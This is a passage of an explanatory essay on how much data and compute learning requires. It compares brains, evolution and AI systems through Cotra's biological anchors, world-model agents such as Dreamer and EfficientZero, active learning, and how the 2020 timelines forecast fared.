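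Some brain activity doesn't clearly fit either reading. Before a young animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous signals sweep across the retina and seem to help wire the visual system. One could regard them as training data that the genome generates. Byrnes doubts that they matter much for the comparison with AI, because they carry very little information and newborns still have to learn language and reasoning from real experience. He thinks they might save a few days of development. Testing this directly would mean replacing the waves with ordinary visual input, which is difficult because the retina keeps producing them.

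Byrnes also warns against using "prior" to mean only what is in the genes, because the first ten days of experience are part of the prior for the eleventh day.

### The evolution anchor

If researchers don't know the brain's learning algorithm, they could in principle repeat the evolutionary search that produced it. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation this would take in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy. Her estimate, called the evolution anchor, is based on the total operations performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. Other biological anchors in the report were based on a single lifetime, the genome and the size of the brain.

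The calculation, as Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) describe it in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, has three inputs:

- Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds.
- About 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time.
- The average animal performed about as many operations as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10,000 FLOP a second.

Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP. Nematodes make up most of the total because there are so many of them. Before farming, there were fewer than 10 million people, who at 10^15 FLOP a second each would have performed only about a thousandth of the nematodes' 10^25 FLOP a second. All the people alive in 2020 would come close to matching the nematodes.

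Some later accounts give 10^45 instead, but that figure isn't Cotra's. Ahuja and Schmidt attribute it to Ege Erdil, who started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and converted it into FLOP using the least energy per FLOP that physics allows. Real animals are much less efficient. Ahuja and Schmidt got 2 × 10^40 when they used the efficiency of the human body instead, and 6 × 10^40 with that of the brain alone. Both are close to Cotra's figure, but they support it only weakly because nobody knows how many FLOP a brain performs.

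Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They assumed 10^19 insects, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. Nematodes add little to this total, because 10^21 worms with about 300 neurons each have fewer neurons altogether than the insects.

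They estimate that simulating a billion years of these neurons within one year would take a computer capable of between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP a second, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP over the year. The range is wide because simulating a neuron might take anything from a few operations a second to more than a billion, depending on how much of its chemistry matters. (The inputs they list seem to give 10^34 FLOP a second for the lower rate, which would put the bottom of the range for the year at 3 × 10^41 FLOP.) Cotra's estimate is therefore close to the low end of theirs, and a more detailed model of a neuron could raise it by many orders of magnitude.

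### Whether evolution gives an upper bound

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so the computation it used should be an upper bound on what engineers need. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* states this argument on the conditions that we can search as well as evolution did and that evolution wasn't lucky. The argument also requires that we can provide a suitable environment at an acceptable cost.

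Animals evolved in a physical world that already existed, while a simulation of evolution has to compute that world. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that the anchor leaves out this computation, and thinks the error could be many orders of magnitude.

The computation needed to simulate the environment depends on how much detail intelligence needs to evolve. Suppose we use as much for the environment as for the nervous systems, 10^25 FLOP a second, which would only double the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, this gives every square metre 20 billion FLOP a second, so a plot ten metres on each side gets 2 trillion, roughly what an ordinary graphics card can do. That might be enough for large animals moving around simple landscapes, but it leaves just 10,000 FLOP a second to simulate each nematode's soil, food and body.

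At the other extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the Earth molecule by molecule. They spent about 20 hours looking for a better figure for the environment and gave up.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such detail is necessary. An environment designed to reward reasoning could be simpler and more effective than nature. Recorded text and video are even easier to provide because they already exist, but a learner can't use a recording to see what would have happened if it had acted differently.

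Most of evolution's computation probably had little to do with intelligence. Much selection went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring, and dangerous surroundings often killed animals before better learning could help them. Engineers could avoid a lot of this. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures.

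Existing models suggest that engineers can use computation far more efficiently than evolution did. At 10^25 FLOP a second, Earth's nervous systems perform as many operations in 50 seconds as xAI used to train Grok 4, yet nobody would expect 50 seconds of evolution to produce a system that can write software. The comparison overstates the engineers' advantage, however, because language models learn from text written by people, and so benefit from what evolution had already achieved.

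The hardest objection to settle is that evolution may have been lucky on Earth. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would look back and see that evolution had succeeded. Our own existence therefore may not tell us how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. If only one planet in a million succeeds, repeating the search would take about a million attempts on average, which would raise the estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^47.

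Shulman and Bostrom show that the answer depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from the fact that one exists. They illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour possibilities in which more people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, which exactly cancels the evidence for heads, leaving the two equally likely.

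The self-indication assumption strongly favours theories in which intelligence evolves often, because they imply more observers like us. It could outweigh almost any evidence that intelligence is rare, which some people see as a reason to reject the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that people evolved is no evidence about how often intelligence evolves, so we have to look for evidence that observers wouldn't be certain to find.

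Convergent evolution is the best evidence of this kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately. Humans could have existed without any of these animals becoming clever, so the fact that they did suggests that evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is not extraordinarily hard.

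It tells us less about the steps before and after. The evolution of nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, may have required great luck. The step from a crow's abilities to a person's may have required it too. No other living species has taken that step, although people may have prevented others from doing so by occupying the same niche first. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by Erdil that selection effects could add up to six orders of magnitude. Under the self-sampling assumption, the logic of the argument sets no maximum.

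The evolution anchor is therefore not a strict upper bound, and Cotra didn't treat it as one. According to Epoch AI, the report gave the anchor a weight of 10% and kept another 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were far too low. It still seems likely that 10^41 FLOP is more than enough, because engineers can avoid much of evolution's waste and needn't copy the world in detail. But that is a judgement about how well people can search, so a more accurate count of worms wouldn't make it more certain.

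The anchor is even weaker as a limit on data, because its inputs imply 10^37 seconds of animal experience, far more than any plausible estimate of what a machine would need. That is about 3 × 10^23 seconds for every token in DeepSeek-V4's training corpus.

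## How exploration, replay and past practice change the count

People bring past experience as well as genes to a new task. By age 17, a teenager has been awake for about 85,000 hours, nearly 3,000 times as long as a thirty-hour course of driving lessons. If we count a learner driver's data only from the first lesson, we leave out all of that earlier experience.

Thirty hours of driving lessons at an average of 30 miles an hour cover about 900 miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 300,000 times as many. This figure doesn't measure how much practice the cars needed, because they could already drive before the count began. It also doesn't include all their practice, because it leaves out simulated miles and earlier tests with a human driver.

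The standard of success also differs between self-driving cars and new drivers. Waymo's cars have had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would over the same distance, whereas new drivers crash more often than experienced ones and can get a licence without proving that they are as safe. Human drivers on comparable roads are in a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles, so a car exactly as safe as they are would have a 5% chance of covering 14 million miles without one. A company therefore needs about 14 million miles without such a crash to be reasonably sure that its cars are no worse than people.

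Before their first driving lesson, a teenager can judge distances, read signs and guess that a child may follow a ball into the street. They have also learned many of the rules of the road from years as a passenger. The lessons mainly teach them how the pedals and wheel control the car, where to look, and how to do several things at once. A network that starts from random parameters has to learn all of this from driving data.

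Byrnes's proposed test is fairer because the algorithm would get 18 years of general experience before its thirty hours of driving. He argues that no existing algorithm could pass, because if one could, companies would have chosen that easy method over what Waymo and Tesla did.

This argument is open to question because a network able to learn this way might be too large to run in a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. Byrnes rejects both this explanation and the suggestion that the training would cost too much.

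Robots have come closest to passing his test. Generalist's GEN-1 learned tasks such as folding boxes from about an hour of robot data each, after pretraining on a collection that had by then reached half a million hours. Half a million hours is about six times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake, and folding boxes is much easier than driving through a city.

### Taking familiar cues out of a video game

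Researchers can't take away a teenager's first 17 years of experience to measure how much it helped, but they can design tasks in which past experience is less useful. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this with games in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*.

In their main game, the player had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They told players to finish quickly but didn't explain the goal. They then made versions that looked or responded differently but had the same layout and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version.

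| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes | 11 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 11 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 14 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 15 |
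| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 minutes | 20 |
| All these visual cues are hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes. The most general knowledge seems to have mattered most. Knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike, saved more time than knowing what a key is for. Infants also learn this general knowledge first. They have a basic notion of objects at two months, but don't recognise particular kinds of object quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months.

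To check that the altered games weren't simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested a learning program that received extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. The main game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. Hiding the objects' meanings, adding decoys or disguising the platforms made no significant difference to the program. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things were made to look different, probably because its convolutional network had a built-in bias toward visual similarity.

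The program took about 4 million actions to finish the small game, while people took 3,000, or 6,500 when unfamiliar textures replaced the pictures. If people acted at a similar rate in the main game, about 3,000 actions a minute, they took about 60,000 actions in the twenty minutes they spent on its hardest version. Hiding the visual cues made people about 11 times slower, but they still used about a sixty-fifth as many actions as the program needed for the small game, which was easier.

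That remaining factor of 65 is not a reliable measure of how much better the human learning algorithm is. People still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. So many people dropped out of the hardest version that the researchers had to raise the pay, so the average may make human players look better than they are. The program was also far less efficient than later ones.

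### Practising inside a learned model

The program learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by rewards. In its simplest form, every attempt has to take place in the real game. Many later programs learn to predict the game and then practise on their own predictions:

- The agent acts in the real environment and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward followed.
- A network, called a world model, trains on these records to predict the next state s and reward r from the current state and action a. In symbols, it learns p(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t).
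- Starting from a stored moment, the agent chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the agent chooses again, for a fixed number of steps.
- Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to favour those that led to high predicted rewards.
- The agent returns to the real environment, where its new experience helps to correct the world model.

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that when a world model is accurate, an agent needs real interaction only to build it. In *Horizon Imagination* (2026), an Atari agent plays 500 rounds of 200 real steps. Each batch of its imagined practice contains 30 sequences of 32 steps, nearly five times as many steps as one round of real play.

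*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a world model with planning. Before each move, the agent samples several actions, uses the model to look a few steps ahead, and devotes more of its search to the promising ones. Training then brings the policy closer to the search result. The agent also repeats the search on old records with its improved model, so it can learn something new from past experience.

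The agent was tested on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. The human players had also had about two hours on each game, according to *EfficientZero*, an explainer of the agent's predecessor. On a scale where 0 means playing at random and 1 means matching the human score, the agent's mean score was 2.4 and its median was 1.3.

But it beat people on only 15 of the 26 games, and three of its best games, Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix, accounted for about half of the mean. In Private Eye, a detective game, it scored 100 points against nearly 70,000 for people. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, it scored zero. On nine games, people beat every program in the comparison. These games mostly reward a long series of correct actions or a systematic search, and understanding the pictures gives a player a large advantage.

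An agent can also learn from this little play without planning in a world model. Schwarzer, Obando Ceron and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, using a larger network that learns to estimate the value of each action. It reached a mean of 2.2 and a median of 0.9 on the same games. It also learned from stored play more often than Wang and colleagues' agent did, so some of the saving in both systems comes from replay.

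### Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft is a harder test because finding a diamond takes a long chain of tasks, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an agent called DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without human examples, within 100 million steps of live play, or 58 days at 20 steps a second.

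Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recordings of hired players. They then taught the agent to imitate useful parts of the recordings and predict rewards, and finally let it improve by playing inside the world model. OpenAI's earlier agent learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video, about 100 times as much, but rarely got further than making sticks.

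Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of its one-hour test games and an iron one in 29%, but it found diamonds in only 0.7%. The researchers also helped it by labelling successes at 20 tasks in the recordings and telling the agent which task to attempt next. The results are therefore strong evidence that imagined practice can add to what a learner gets from recordings, but not that 2,541 hours of recordings are enough to learn to play like an experienced person.

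The team found that the world model could learn to predict what actions do even when most of the recordings didn't include the players' actions. With actions for only 100 hours, it achieved 85% of the benefit of having actions for all the recordings on one measure of picture accuracy, and 100% on another. This could help with robots, because recordings that include their motor commands are scarce.

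Robots have more trouble with imagined practice because small prediction errors add up. If each imagined step had a 2% chance of going badly wrong, all 15 steps of a 15-step sequence would go right 74% of the time, but a 32-step sequence would succeed only 52% of the time. *PlayWorld* (2026) notes that even small errors can quickly produce impossible events when a robot handles objects. *RISE* (2026) therefore allows at most two consecutive rounds of imagined interaction from each recorded moment.

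Practice can also make a world model less reliable. As a robot's policy improves, the robot reaches situations that the original recordings didn't cover, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed model fails most often there. One remedy is to keep adding real trials. In *VLAW* (2026), a robot failed to grasp a scoop. The researchers started the world model from the first frame of the real attempt, searched for imagined attempts that succeeded, and trained the robot on those. The robot still needed real experience, but it could learn more from each attempt because real failures helped direct the imagined practice.

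### Whether imagined experience counts as data

An agent computes its imagined games from its records and its priors, so they can't contain any new information about the world. They can still be useful, because working out the consequences of what one knows takes effort. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess has all the information needed to play perfectly, but nobody can work out how.

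D(L, S) is the amount of experience a learner L needs to reach a standard S. Imagined and replayed experience shouldn't be added to D, because they are part of how L learns, and the compute they use is counted as training compute. This is also the useful count for engineers. *Rollback* (2026), for instance, aims to improve robots with as little physical interaction as possible, because each real attempt occupies a robot and someone has to reset the scene.

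Byrnes objects to using this count to compare machines with people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, in one case for about 40 million games. Byrnes says that even if someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He adds that a person who imagines a game of chess is usually not paying attention to anything else, so imagined practice takes the place of new experience.

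His point about time is strong. Playing 40 million games at one minute each would take 76 years without a break, so no chess player can have practised that much, even in imagination. A system that learned from 100 real games and millions of imagined ones would be very sample efficient by the usual definition, but it would not show that machines can learn as much as people from the same total practice, real and imagined. Wang and colleagues' agent likewise matches people in hours of real play on some games, but it replays and imagines much more.

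The dispute would matter less if brains did something similar on a large scale. In *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep*, Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded from the hippocampus of rats, where particular cells fire when the animal is in particular places. Cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In *Memory of Sequential Experience in the Hippocampus during Slow Wave Sleep*, Lee and Wilson (2002) found that the cells also fired in the same order as when the rat had run along a track, but about 20 times faster.

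Replay seems to help with learning. In *Selective Suppression of Hippocampal Ripples Impairs Spatial Memory*, Girardeau and colleagues (2009) interrupted the bursts of activity that usually accompany replay while rats rested after training. These rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same electrical stimulation at other moments. In *Hippocampal Replay Is Not a Simple Function of Experience*, Gupta and colleagues (2010) found that replay can also produce sequences matching routes the rats had never taken.

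Byrnes's point about attention applies less during sleep, when an animal isn't missing much. But even eight hours of replay a night, at 20 times the original speed, would add only 160 hours of experience to a person's 16 waking hours, a ratio of ten to one. The true ratio is probably much lower, because replay comes in short bursts. AlphaZero's hypothetical ratio of imagined to real games is 400,000 to one. Known forms of replay therefore can't make human practice comparable to AlphaZero's unless the brain also has much faster ways to imagine events, which Byrnes doubts.

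### Choosing what to learn from

A child can also learn more from each experience by asking a question, picking up an object or trying something out. Researchers call this active learning, and in the best cases it greatly reduces the number of examples a learner needs.

Suppose we want to find the temperature at which a wax melts, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees. If someone else picks the test temperatures at random, the gap between the hottest solid sample and the coolest melted one is roughly proportional to 1/n after n tests, so finding the melting point to within one degree takes on the order of 100 tests. If we choose the temperatures ourselves, we can start at 50, move to 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Seven tests are then enough, because seven halvings divide the range by 2^7, or 128.

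Finding the threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε random examples, but only about log2(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. For an accuracy of one part in a million, that is about a million random examples or 20 chosen ones.

Branwen mentions in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that savings of this kind could in theory explain the whole data gap. But choosing examples can only help so much, because a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so a learner with b unknown bits needs at least b answers. The formula for a finite set of hypotheses shows that about 0.69b/ε random examples are enough to reach an error rate of ε. At an error rate of 1%, choosing perfectly would therefore reduce that number by a factor of about 69. A 300,000-fold reduction would require an error rate below about one in 400,000. This is only a rough guide, because fewer random examples than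 the formula gives might be enough, and most answers in real life contain more than one bit.

Many problems also don't allow such efficient questions. If a glass shatters at just one pitch out of a thousand, each failed test rules out only one pitch, and even the best strategy takes about 500 tests on average. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is It Better to Select or to Receive?*, found a similar difference in people. Adults learned a rule based on one feature faster when they chose their own examples, but choosing gave no clear advantage when the rule combined two features.

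Branwen doubts that active learning explains much in practice, because children don't seem to choose what to learn from very well. They watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game almost at random. Branwen once spent weeks running Mario into the first pit just to hear the sound, and asks what anyone could learn from the 5,000th repetition.

Experimental results are more favourable. In *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or float in the air. Afterwards, infants who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it, both sensible ways to test what had surprised them.

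Repetition can be useful too. *Get the Story Straight* (Horst, Parsons and Bryan, 2011) compared three-year-olds who heard the same stories repeatedly with three-year-olds who heard different ones. Both groups heard the new words equally often, but the children who heard the same stories learned more of them. This doesn't show that repeating the same mistake thousands of times is useful.

Careful exploration is not always best, either. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, 30 adults saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A child who knows less about games might have done better than the adults.

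Control over experience can matter even when it doesn't change what the learner sees. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, Held and Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in darkness except for short sessions in a striped drum. One kitten walked around, and its movements pulled the other along in a small carriage, so both saw much the same thing. Only the kittens that walked learned to use sight normally to place their paws and avoid a drop. Like the kittens in the carriage, a model trained on head-camera video doesn't control the movements that change its view. It could still learn to recognise objects, as the image models trained on a simulated chick's view did, but it may have serious difficulty learning how to act.

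## Estimating training compute from brains and how the forecasts fared

To turn an amount of experience into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much computation each second of experience requires and when developers could afford the total. In the best-known attempt, a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much training compute a "transformative" model would need, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that developers would use the network designs and training methods of 2020. A later method that let a model learn twice as much from each operation would need half as many operations.

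The evolution anchor, at 10^41 FLOP, is the largest of her figures. Most of the others start from the computation of a single brain.

### How fast a brain computes

Brains don't perform FLOP, but we can ask how many FLOP a second a computer would need to do what a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, then also at Open Philanthropy, tried to answer this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). His main method counts the signals that arrive at synapses:

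- The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
- On average, a spike reaches each synapse somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. This makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second.
- Imitating the effect of one arrival takes perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP.

Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. The last input is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry matters for thought.

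Another method scales up from a part of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate. In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the work of a retina takes about 10^9 operations a second. He took the brain to be roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives about 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain.

Physics limits how much computation the brain can do. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases several bits, the brain can't do the equivalent of much more than 10^21 FLOP a second.

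Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. Cotra used roughly 10^15 as her median estimate.

### The lifetime anchor

The simplest anchor assumes that a machine could learn with about as much computation as a person uses in growing up. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes (2021) sets out the first two steps of Cotra's calculation, and Epoch AI gives the final figure:

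- A person reaches adulthood in about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP a second, this comes to 10^24 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019.
- Cotra expected a machine to learn less efficiently than a brain, and multiplied by about 1,000. The total is now 10^27.
- She then ruled out the lowest amounts, because developers had already used nearly that much without producing anything transformative. This raised the median to 10^28.

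The two adjustments account for four orders of magnitude, as much as the whole width of Carlsmith's main range.

### Training a network the size of a brain

Cotra put most of her weight on three neural network anchors. These estimate what it would take to train a brain-sized network by the usual methods, without assuming that it learns as quickly as a child. The total is

training compute = F × H × D.

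F is the number of FLOP the network performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the network takes in as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. D is the number of samples the network needs, which depends on how many parameters it has. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience in each sample.

Horizon length, the least familiar of these, is how long it takes to tell whether a change to a network has improved its performance. If the network labels a photograph as a cat, a second is enough to tell whether it was right. If it chooses a research project, months may pass before anyone can tell whether the choice was good, and a slight improvement in its choices would take just as long to detect.

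The medium-horizon anchor works out as follows:

- Cotra assumed that a network would need to be about ten times the size of a brain, in case it used its capacity less well, as Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*. F is therefore 10^16.
- Networks in 2020 had a fairly stable ratio of parameters to operations. Applying it here gives about 300 trillion parameters.
- Horizons in this anchor run from 1,000 to 1 million seconds. The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours.
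- The anchor's median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Dividing by F and H leaves about 10^14 samples, or one for every three parameters.

At nine hours each, those samples contain about 100 billion years of experience. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 10^31 FLOP for a network of the same size. We would expect this to be close to Cotra's short-horizon figure, as it is, because a reader takes only about a fifth of a second to read a token.

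The genome anchor also uses a brain's worth of operations per second, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. It treats training as a faster version of evolution, in which a genome's success becomes clear only after years. With a horizon of one year, its median implies about 3 billion samples.

The table lists all of Cotra's anchors. The experience column divides each neural network and genome median by 10^16 FLOP a second.

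| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Experience implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 32 years, before the upward adjustments |
| Short horizon (1 to 1,000 seconds) | 10^32 | 15% | 320 million years |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 3 billion years |
| Medium horizon (1,000 to 1 million seconds) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 100 billion years |
| Long horizon (1 million to 1 billion seconds) | 10^37 | 20% | 30 trillion years |
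| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 3 × 10^29 animal years |
| All of these are far too low | – | 10% | – |

DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens would take about 220,000 years to read at three and a half words a second. Even the short-horizon anchor requires more than 1,000 times as much data.

Horizon length has the largest effect on these totals. It ranges from one second to a billion seconds, or nine orders of magnitude, and Cotra named it as her main source of uncertainty. The estimate of the brain's compute has the second-largest effect. A tenfold change in it changes F tenfold, and because Cotra ties parameters to F and samples to parameters, it changes D by nearly as much. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain therefore becomes almost eight in the totals, except in the lifetime anchor, where it stays at four.

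### From computation to a date

According to Karnofsky, training a brain-sized network on tasks that take days or months would have cost around a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices. Cotra expected three trends to make such training affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen by about six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP.

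Combining these trends with the weighted anchors gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra took 2050 as her median. She thought the method would overestimate the probability for the next few years, when datasets or regulation might hold developers back, and underestimate it for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found another approach.

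### Why the lifetime anchor got 5%

One of Cotra's two main reasons for giving the lifetime anchor so little weight was that it fitted badly with what she knew about neural networks. For so little computation to be enough, a transformative model would have to perform only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, thousands of times fewer than a brain, and learn from samples of 1 to 10 seconds. She thought the first condition quite unlikely and the second somewhat unlikely.

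Her second reason was that several companies could already have afforded the training. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. If $30 million to $1 billion was enough to train a machine that would transform the economy, it seemed odd that nobody had done so.

Byrnes rejects both reasons because he assumes that the brain uses a learning algorithm fundamentally different from those of today's networks, and that people could understand this algorithm but haven't yet found it. If so, scaling laws for existing networks wouldn't apply to it, and no company could have trained a model with it.

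Byrnes also objects to multiplying by 1,000. Cotra partly justified this by comparing human technology with nature. Our machines typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, and take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. But Carlsmith's figure is in FLOP, so it already accounts for the inefficiency of doing a brain's work on a computer. Byrnes checks this by comparing energy use. At 5 billion FLOP per joule, 10^15 FLOP a second takes 200 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. The computer is already 10,000 times less efficient, so multiplying by another 1,000 would count the same disadvantage twice.

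Byrnes would expect the factor to be well below one, since running an algorithm directly takes less computation than simulating the cells that run it. For instance, some circuits of about 30 neurons produce a steady rhythm. Simulating every cell and connection takes far more computation than calculating a sine wave, which a program can do in one line. On his assumptions, he thought it plausible (more than 25% likely) that training would cost less than $10 million, and that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years of the discovery.

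The point about double counting is a good one, but it doesn't address Cotra's other reason for the factor, which is that existing models need far more data than a person does. Byrnes answers that a brain-like algorithm would presumably learn from as little data as a brain. That follows from his assumptions, but he says he doesn't entirely believe them and offers no evidence for them in that essay. The weight the lifetime anchor deserves therefore depends mainly on how likely researchers are to find such an algorithm, which we can't estimate by calculating brain FLOP.

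### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that no weighting of the anchors could help. He thinks brains and machines use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. As an analogy, he points out that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with that much power.

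Moravec made a forecast of this kind in 1988. He expected human-level machines between 2010 and 2020, when computers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had used a larger estimate but repeated Moravec's mistake of assuming that a known amount of computation would produce a known result. He was also suspicious that her median was 30 years away, which is where forecasts always place strong AI, according to a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt.

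Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, concedes much of this in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He says developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI the way the calculation imagines, by training one giant network on long tasks through trial and error. They may also lack the right data or training environments even when they have enough computation. He still finds the method useful for setting rough limits on the date. He reasons that if an expensive route would work, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one by the time developers can afford it.

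Karnofsky used this reasoning to set out which probabilities he would find hard to understand:

| Transformative AI by | His own estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

Yudkowsky replied that the expensive route sets a limit only if it works, and he suspected that it wouldn't. He guessed that a network with GPT's design, trained by the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since gone well past that level, which makes Karnofsky's assumption look like the better one. This was not a pure test of Yudkowsky's guess, though, because developers also added a great deal of reinforcement learning.

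However, the logic of the reply supports only half of Karnofsky's table. Knowing that some amount of computation is enough can give us reason to doubt that success will come very late, but not that it will come early, because a much smaller amount might also be enough. Karnofsky needed a separate argument for his upper limit of 50% for 2036. He argued that 15 years might be too short to find the right training data, and he saw no particular reason to expect a new approach in that time. In replying to Yudkowsky, he also said that the report gave people who expected AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

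### How the forecast fared

By 2026, a median forecast in the 2050s looked much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) writes that most current estimates of when artificial general intelligence will arrive fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022.

Alexander traces most of the error to one input, relying on a 2025 analysis by John Crox. Crox compared the growth rates that Cotra assumed, and those that Tom Davidson assumed in a 2023 update of her model, with Epoch AI's estimates of the actual rates. The table shows these rates as yearly multiples. The 2.8 is the first column's total divided by its rate of algorithmic progress.

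| | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in a training run | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Effective compute gives more weight to operations run with better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. Most of the rest probably comes from the length of training runs, which both forecasters had treated as fixed.

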